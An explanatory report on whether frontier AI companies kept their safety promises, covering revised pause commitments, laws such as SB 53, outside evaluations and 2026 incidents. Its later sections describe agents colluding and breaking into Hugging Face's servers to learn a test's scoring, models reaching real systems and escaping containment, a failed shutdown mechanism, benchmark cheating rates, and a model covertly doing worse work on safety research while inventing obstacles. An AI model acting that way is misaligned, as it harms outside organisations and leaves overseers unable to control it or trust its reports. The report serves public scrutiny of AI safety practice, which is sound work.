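Each z is the model's score on one test, adjusted so that the tests are on the same scale. The weights, w, capture as much of the variation between models as possible. Finally, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capability and by their results on a safety test, and compared the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

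Scores on several well-known safety tests closely tracked how capable the model was. One of these tests was TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. A company could train a larger model, get a better TruthfulQA score and report progress on safety without doing any separate safety work. Other tests did not have this problem. On a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, more capable models looked less safe because they knew more.

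An improvement can be valuable even when the correlation is high. Someone who asks a chatbot about medicine benefits from a more truthful answer, whatever the company did to produce it. The finding means only that we cannot tell from the score whether the company did anything for safety beyond making the model better in general. It is not evidence that a particular company set out to deceive anyone, and the models in the study are now very old.

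Ren and another team followed this up in 2025 with MASK, a test that separates honesty from accuracy. They questioned models to find out what they believed, then pressured them to say something else. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. Critics can therefore ask a company that advertises honesty for its results on a specific test, one that a model does not automatically pass by knowing more.

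Dan Hendrycks worked on both papers and later organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, so its complaint about "safety branding" is not independent support for the idea. The statement does add investors as possible victims. If Anthropic falsely told investors that it had completed a certain safety test, they could complain much as Presto's investors could. "We are the safe AI company" is too vague to support such a complaint. A funder that paid for safety research could also have a good case if the company spent the money on ordinary product development, but Ren and colleagues do not identify anyone who lost money in this way.

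### Who relied on the word?

In the strongest of these cases, somebody relied on the word and can show a loss. Presto's investors can point to what they paid for their shares, and Cox's customers can point to their bills. The developer in Lyon could point to the cost of replacing Llama 4. Microsoft could have shown a loss if OpenAI had declared AGI while the clause was in force.

A company can lose money because of a false claim it never believed. American law also lets a company sue a competitor over false advertising, as Troutman Pepper Locke explains. If one firm honestly sells a simple scheduling program and its rival falsely calls a similar program "AI-powered", the honest firm may lose customers. It would have to show that the claim mattered to buyers and that it had lost sales or was likely to. The FTC does not need to wait for a loss, but it must also show that the claim would have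 mattered to the people who heard it.

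## Have the companies kept their safety promises?

Most disputes over the companies' safety promises are about promises that a company publicly rewrote, and only a few are about promises that it plainly broke. A company breaks a promise if it fails to do what its own rules required at the time. If it changes the rules before the required action is due, it has revised the promise, though that may still be unfair to people who relied on the old version.

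Some promises are too vague to break. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would judge whether a rival met those conditions, and a company seems unlikely to admit that one had.

### How a safety framework works

A company that follows a safety framework works through roughly these steps:

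1. It names a danger, such as biological weapons.
2. It sets a capability threshold. One of Anthropic's is the ability to give significant help with such a weapon to people who have only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree.
3. It tests its models to see how close they are to the threshold.
4. If a model reaches the threshold, the company adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and better protection against theft of the weights.
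5. If the safeguards are not ready, it holds the model back or stops training it.

Testing has proved harder than the companies expected. Anthropic (2026) explains that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, though passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. Laboratory trials would be better evidence, but they take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the trials finish.

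Anthropic followed a cautious reading of its promise in May 2025, when it switched on its stricter safeguards without being sure that its models needed them. It had relaxed some of the rules shortly before, according to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). In March it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next level of danger by the time it had models at the current one. On 14 May it decided that its security at the current level did not have to withstand sophisticated insiders, such as an employee able to steal the model weights. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could do this and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round the filters.

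Anthropic has also promised to maintain these safeguards. In August 2026 it disclosed a gap in its filters that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog. The gap is closer to a broken promise than the rule changes are, although Anthropic reported it itself.

### First promises and later versions

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers said companies that weakened their pledges to pause were "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The companies' original promises differed, and some allowed more leeway than others.

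| Company | Early promise | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: pause if adequate safeguards were not ready | 2026: promises to delay only in certain competitive situations |
| OpenAI | 2023: not release a model that still posed more than "medium" risk after safeguards, or develop one further above "high" | 2025: may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
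| Google DeepMind | 2024: put a model on hold, or take other precautions, if it neared a threshold before safeguards were ready | 2025: may make some safeguards depend on whether other developers adopt them |
| Meta | 2025: stop developing a model if it posed a "critical" risk that Meta could not reduce | 2026: the institute's reviewers list Meta among the companies that weakened or dropped such a pledge |
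| xAI | February 2025: a draft framework, with a final version to follow within three months | August 2025: published the final version, about three months late |

OpenAI said it would use its 2025 clause to relax a requirement only after confirming that the risks had changed, announcing the change publicly and checking that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Outsiders could therefore catch OpenAI if it relaxed a requirement in secret, but they would have to take its word about the risks.

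A precise promise can also set a low standard. xAI's August 2025 framework set a limit on dishonesty as measured by MASK, which tests whether a model lies under pressure. A model could be dishonest in just under half of the cases and still pass.

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI, over four years. It disbanded the team responsible less than a year later, and people familiar with the team told Fortune that it had never received close to that share. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI has broken the promise, because it gave itself until 2027 and does not publish how it allocates its computing power.

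### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic loosened other parts of the policy in October 2024 but kept its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

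Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of the policy. The policy now lists safeguards that Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its rivals do, and a more demanding set that it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations:

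- **It is clearly ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead.
- **Its competitors are all careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good.

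Neither situation looks likely soon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). With rivals that close, Anthropic would struggle to find clear evidence of a lead, and one careless competitor would release it from the other promise. Anthropic adds that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, which is too vague to break, since a company can consider pausing and then carry on.

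The AI writer Mowshowitz says in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. Firstpost reports that the company confirmed it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause". But Anthropic published the change, and wrote that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while less careful rivals continued. If that is true, Anthropic never failed to pause when its rules required it, so it revised its promise rather than breaking it.

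Critics can still object to the revision. A promise to stop matters most when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, so it could have written an exception for them then. People also relied on what Anthropic said. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice at Anthropic, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. An engineer who gave up another job in 2024 because of the pause commitment has a stronger complaint than someone who only admired it.

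Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, thinks specific commitments were a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. Mowshowitz notes that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments. The goals have had some effect. Anthropic aimed to build an internal system that would find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it offers rewards for doing so. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished this work in October 2026, nearly three months early. But Anthropic itself judged whether it had succeeded, and missing the goal would not have obliged it to stop anything.

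### Would a pause by one company hand the lead to others?

Anthropic's main reason for dropping the promise is that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the company that paused could no longer do useful safety research. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The head of Google DeepMind has expressed similar concerns.

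The strength of this argument depends on the length of the pause and the size of the lead. A company three months ahead can pause for six weeks and still be in front. The argument also depends on the rivals being less careful, which each of them would deny about itself.

A partial test came on 30 November 2026, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights from theft and improve the model's alignment. He said that no security incident had prompted the decision. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January, and that its shares rose about 7% after the announcement. Hours later, OpenAI's leaders wrote that they had taken a similar step with their next flagship model, according to Deutscher (2026), in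 *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*.

Anthropic delayed a model until its safeguards were better, which is roughly what it had promised to do before February, and investors did not punish it. This weakens the claim that no company can afford to stop alone. However, one day's share price is weak evidence, and a delay longer than six weeks could cost far more. Anthropic points out that RAND, a research institute, calls the highest of RAND's security standards for model weights "currently not possible". A promise to pause until Anthropic met that standard could have stopped it for years.

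That is a good reason to make an exception for safeguards nobody can yet build, but it does not explain why Anthropic also dropped the promise for safeguards it could build in a few months. OpenAI's 2025 clause is a narrower response to the same worry, because it applies only after a rival has released a dangerous system.

Companies could also avoid the problem if the law slowed all of them at once, which Amodei now advocates. He proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait by itself. If safety requires 60 days, the difference shows how much less time Anthropic thinks it can wait when acting alone.

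### What happened at Anthropic's threshold

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase.

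"Double" means two years of progress in one, and because progress multiplies, that is much more than twice the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient:

normal year: 3 × 3 = 9 times

year at double the rate: 9 × 9 = 81 times

On 8 July 2026 Anthropic revised the definition so that the threshold would not count as met if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thinks it plausible that the models Anthropic had a week later had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic may have had good technical reasons, but the change shows why outsiders distrust thresholds that a company can redefine as it approaches them.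 In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects any frontier company to change or otherwise get round its threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He would prefer companies to honour their thresholds even then.

In an amendment to its share prospectus, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the document. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had occurred in the past. On 10 November it wrote that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

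A day earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not think its new Mythos 5.2 model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the pace of research. The prospectus disclosed the decision, but two days after the amendment, Zinner could find no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

Anthropic did not have to stop. At this threshold, it plans to research stronger security, keep records of all critical development work, check its models for dangerous behaviour and report what it finds. An outside expert must also review any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model over the threshold. This duty and the two promises to delay apply to particular models, but Anthropic's statement was about expected progress, so it is unclear whether the statement triggered any of them. Anthropic wrote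 that it was still "evaluating the implications".

Anthropic's policy until February included a promise not to train or deploy a model over such a threshold without adequate safeguards. That policy defined the threshold differently, so the promise might not have applied. But less than nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic was near the point where keeping it might have meant holding back a model.

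### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies also promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks before a summit in France the following February. They included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai). All 16 promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds.

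The Seoul text has no exception for competition. If a company trains a model over its threshold without adequate safeguards, it breaks the promise even if a rival would otherwise have taken the lead. Anthropic's argument for version 3.0 therefore does not release the company from its Seoul commitment. But each company chooses its own thresholds and can change them, so a breach would be hard to prove.

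It is much easier to check whether a company published a framework. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mistral and Z.ai still have not. If so, both broke their promise. When Axios asked about the institute's report, Mistral replied that businesses decide how to use its open-weight models and can add the safety controls they need. That is a reasonable view of who should control the models, but it would not excuse failing to publish a framework, because Mistral already made open-weight models when it promised to publish one.

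In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of another breach. Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model that March, about three weeks before it published any safety information about the model. Google said it was meeting its Seoul commitments. No court or regulator enforces those commitments, so nobody ruled on the dispute.

### What the law now requires

California has made some of these promises enforceable. Since January 2026, a state law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish and explain any major change to the framework within 30 days, report serious safety incidents to the state, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. However, a company may still be able to weaken its framework legally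 if it does so openly.

If Anthropic departed from its Responsible Scaling Policy, it would not necessarily break the law, so critics also need to check which document the law covers. Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and says it meets the law's requirements through public documents that include a separate Frontier Compliance Framework.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. OpenAI had treated its GPT-5.3-Codex model as highly capable at cyberattacks. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting against its developers' wishes, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the rule only for models that could also work independently for long periods. The attorney general's office would not confirm or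 deny that it was investigating. Before SB 53, unclear wording in a framework mainly threatened OpenAI's reputation, but now a court may have to decide what the wording means.

The EU AI Act requires suppliers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, whatever they have promised. A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 offers them one way to comply. Companies that sign it agree to write a safety framework, follow it and give it to the EU's AI Office. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta still has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Under the Act, the European Commission could start fining these suppliers in August 2026.

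Neither law gives outside evaluators a general power to stop a release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives that would require frontier companies to admit outside evaluators during model development. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that such evaluators can find faults but cannot change what companies do without other measures, such as a requirement to fix the faults.

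### Who controls the company?

OpenAI also promised that a nonprofit would control it. It began as a nonprofit in 2015, and in 2019 it set up a business under the nonprofit's control to raise money. It capped investors' profits, with a limit of 100 times their investment for the earliest investors. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control over the business. Former employees and others objected, and OpenAI dropped the proposal in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. That October the business became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.

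OpenAI therefore kept its promise of nonprofit control but abandoned the caps. If the company earns the enormous sums the caps were designed for, the public will probably get a much smaller share through the nonprofit than OpenAI first promised. The nonprofit's control may also be weaker than it sounds, because almost the same people sat on both boards when the change took effect. But the attorneys general obtained conditions that a voluntary framework lacks. A safety committee at the nonprofit can halt a release, and the company's directors must put its mission ahead of profit in safety decisions.

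The members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust hold no shares in the company and choose some of its directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Anthropic must consult the trust before changing its Responsible Scaling Policy, but the board approves the change, so the trust cannot veto a weaker policy.

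## What do outside checks and incidents show about safety practice?

Outsiders who examined the frontier companies in 2026 gave even the best of them mediocre marks for safety. That summer and autumn, several companies' models accessed computer systems without permission. Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the companies, so critics have to judge the companies' reporting as well as the failures.

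### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, from tests for dangerous abilities to the treatment of whistleblowers. Seven outside experts graded each company in each domain, and the institute averaged their grades. The table gives the overall results and the grades for four of the domains. "Existential safety" covers a company's plans for preventing AI from causing human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

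| Company | Overall (score out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Governance | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C- | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | D | F |
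| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D- | F |

The letter grades make some small differences look large. OpenAI fell from a C+ the previous winter to a C, but it missed another C+ by only 0.02 points. Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04 points. The gap between the top three companies and the bottom three is too wide to be an effect of the grade cutoffs.

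The institute campaigns on AI risk, and some of its indicators reflect that. One is whether a company endorsed the October 2025 statement against building superintelligence, which the institute organised. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, and three of the four received failing grades, so their grades partly reflect not answering the survey. The seven reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, and their individual grades are confidential, so readers can't tell whether they agreed.

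A company could therefore reasonably reject its overall grade, but specific findings that anyone can check, such as a missing safety framework, would be harder to dismiss. The institute also recommends that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override its internal safety advisory group, and says it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

The reviewers saw no evidence from after 3 June, so the grades do not take account of the incidents described below.

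### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit evaluator, has seen far more of Anthropic's private evidence than the institute has. It reviews the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

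One part of the August report concerns misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) include these:

- Its models probably do not have strong abilities that they are hiding.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere and has gone unnoticed is "very unlikely".
- If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic's safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

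In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

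METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about July's models, but METR's reason for agreeing becomes weaker each time Anthropic releases a more capable model. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's agreement may therefore not apply to newer models for long.

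The October review was limited. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their effort "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, though METR says that Anthropic removed nothing and that the conclusions did not change. In November METR had much better access but could publish less of what it saw. Anthropic allowed it to state its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but readers have to trust METR's judgement about evidence that METR itself says could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

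### How often do the models cheat?

Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, began publishing its own test results in early December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* records how often agents cheat on assigned tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7, from xAI, cheated in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

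The results are more useful for choosing a model than for grading a company, because Google's two models scored further apart than Anthropic's and xAI's. They don't measure how often an agent will cheat at work, where the rate will be lower if Gray Swan's scenarios offer more opportunities to cheat than ordinary tasks do. But the test uses the same scenarios for every model, which a company's reports on its own models cannot do.

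A good result for one model is also weak evidence about the other models a company is training. OpenAI had the lowest rate in December, but a few months earlier its unreleased models had caused the most serious incident of the year.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into its systems.

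OpenAI was using a difficult test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack, and had turned off some of the safeguards that its public products have. It meant each agent to work alone, without open internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents instead exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

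No human had told the agents to attack anyone. Many had tasks that may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents' written reasoning suggests that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. In some of it, they described the attack as outside the scope of the task and probably unauthorised. The attack didn't improve their results, because they had misunderstood the scoring.

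The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also used accounts on four other online services and later gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data and products were not affected.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. When these activities helped cause an outage in July, the leaders who handled the outage did not know what the team had seen, and OpenAI restarted the tests within days. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm three days later, and the company announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

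The alarm came late because OpenAI had monitored the work it considered riskiest, such as its largest training runs, but not every test or training run in which models could use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes rules the company introduced in August, which require monitoring for all such training and tests of its more capable models. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. The company also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer.

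OpenAI responded to the incident with a pause and monitoring, which took time and money. But the company had kept testing agents after one of its own teams saw them get round its controls. That was an organisational failure, which OpenAI could have avoided without any new discovery in AI safety.

### Accidents during tests of Claude

Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own hacking tests and, on 30 July, disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth, from January, which the company had missed. Anthropic found that case in August while gathering records to show METR, then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

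These cases differ from OpenAI's. Claude was told in the tests that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that Claude did not technically escape. Anthropic's mistake was to run the tests without checking the connection. The same outside partner had built all four tests.

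The British government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on, which was its normal practice at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and affected real people and organisations. The institute has since stopped allowing internet access by default.

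In all these cases, someone was testing a model's hacking ability with its safeguards off. Safety frameworks call for such tests because testing with the safeguards on would underestimate what a thief could do with a stolen model. The tests are necessary, but they need at least as much protection as a public release. Using outside testers doesn't remove the danger, since a government institute and a contractor made the same kind of mistake as the companies.

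### A second escape and a second pause

On 20 September, about a month after OpenAI announced its stricter rules, one of its research models gained limited internet access during training. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models that day and resumed on 1 October. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the mechanism for shutting the model down also failed.

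OpenAI reacted much faster than in the summer, when it took weeks to understand what its agents were doing, but the first fixes had not been enough. On 23 October the company said it would cut off all internet access during frontier training (Campbell 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* added that a central system could now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Outsiders have only OpenAI's own statement as evidence for this figure. An unannounced drill watched by an independent observer would be better evidence.

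OpenAI also shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that it had planned to release in October, according to a 28 September Reuters article, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. It had reportedly shown more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

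OpenAI gave up a planned release while its rivals were still selling new models, which is good evidence against the claim that safety tests never change what a company does. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had published the standard and the scores, because a company can also delay a product for commercial reasons and mention only the safety ones.

### Worse work on safety research

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reported the finding that most directly threatens the companies' plans. After staff noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning solutions that worked and inventing obstacles, they gave it matched coding tasks described either as safety research or as research to make models more capable. It completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was labelled safety research and about 16% when it was labelled capabilities research. GPT-5.6 Sol,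 an earlier model, showed essentially no gap.

The drop was associated with ethical doubts in the model's reasoning. Some safety research requires unpleasant work, such as teaching a model to evade monitoring so that researchers can improve the monitors. OpenAI accepts that the model would arguably have been right to refuse many of these tasks openly. Instead, it did worse work without telling the researchers, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

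The frontier companies use their models for a growing share of their research, including safety research. If a model does this work badly and reports that it did its best, a company may abandon a good safety method because it appeared to fail. The experiment covers only one model and one set of tasks, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that people need to check a model's safety research independently.

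### How should people read a company's disclosures?

OpenAI published that finding about its own product, and no outsider had forced it to. A reader who simply counts embarrassing reports will conclude that OpenAI and Anthropic are the most dangerous companies. But the count depends on three things:

incidents the public knows about = incidents that happened × share the company found × share it disclosed

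Suppose one company has five incidents, finds four and publishes all four. Another has forty, finds ten and publishes one. The second company looks four times as safe, although it had eight times as many incidents.

There is evidence that the public count of incidents is too low. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR documented dozens of further incidents across the major companies. Even a company looking for incidents can overlook one, as Anthropic did with a case from January.

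Anthropic also makes many admissions in its August risk report. Mowshowitz highlights a run that trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour, and a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. Outsiders would probably not have learned of either if Anthropic hadn't disclosed it. Critics who use such admissions only to attack a company give every company a reason to publish less.

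However, Hugging Face had to deal with the same break-in whether or not OpenAI explained it well. It makes sense to credit a company for candour and still criticize it for poor containment.

Companies also choose what to disclose first about an incident. In July, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated" and said that the models had been trying to obtain the test's solutions. The fuller account in August showed that agents had been reaching the internet since May, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents focused more on the scoring than on the answers. The early version may have been an honest mistake during a confusing week, but critics should be cautious about basing their arguments on a company's first statement.

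Required reporting would make companies easier to compare if the rules cover the right events. The AI Kill Switch Act, proposed in the US Congress, would require reports of some serious incidents, but only those outside structured testing, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, so OpenAI might not have had to report it. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because of the model's hacking ability. It told the White House voluntarily, an official said to Axios (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

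### Late and missing documents

Companies usually publish a model card or system card with a new model, describing their tests and the results. Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro late, which prompted the complaint from British parliamentarians. xAI was also late, releasing Grok 4 in July 2025 and its model card in August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

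A late card matters because people use the model before it is published. A hospital that adopts a model in the first week cannot take account of a weakness that the company does not describe until the fourth. OpenAI's excuse is reasonable if a model is less capable than one the company has already tested and documented, but OpenAI itself decides whether that is true.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time they release it. Publishing late, which was legal in 2025, could therefore be illegal in 2026. The requirement does not guarantee that a report is informative. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Anthropic a B+ for information sharing, but no company outside the top three received more than a D+.

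### Can employees speak up?

Employees may know about problems that no outsider would think to ask about. In May 2024 the American news site Vox reported that under OpenAI's exit agreements, former employees could lose their shares in the company if they criticised it. OpenAI apologised and released them from those terms.

The institute's reviewers found Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable, but thought the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. They urged Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek to adopt and publicise whistleblowing policies. Written policies are easier to grade than culture, so a company can score well even if its staff are afraid to speak up.

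SB 53 forbids large developers from punishing employees for reporting a catastrophic danger if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It also requires these developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel. Other employees who notice a danger may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report illegal acts. Many dangerous practices in AI are legal, so these employees may risk punishment for reporting them.

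Information about the early signs of OpenAI's problem in May did not reach the people who needed it. There is no evidence that anyone silenced the team that saw the signs, so protection from punishment would not have solved the problem. Companies also need a rule about who must receive such reports and how soon they must respond.

### How independent are the evaluators?

Amodei wants evaluators such as METR to work inside frontier companies, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis, but it can redact confidential information.

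Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He adds that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic can revoke its access at any time. Olson reports wider doubts about safety organisations that employ former staff of AI companies, accept free use of the companies' models or take money from funders worried about human extinction.

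METR's record partly answers the concern about its ties to AI companies. It has publicly told Anthropic that one risk report did not support its own conclusion, that another was far from adequate and that the company had understated how much AI was speeding up its research. An evaluator that existed to flatter Anthropic would be unlikely to write such reviews. METR also took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. But ties can also affect which questions an evaluator asks, and public disagreement doesn't rule that out.

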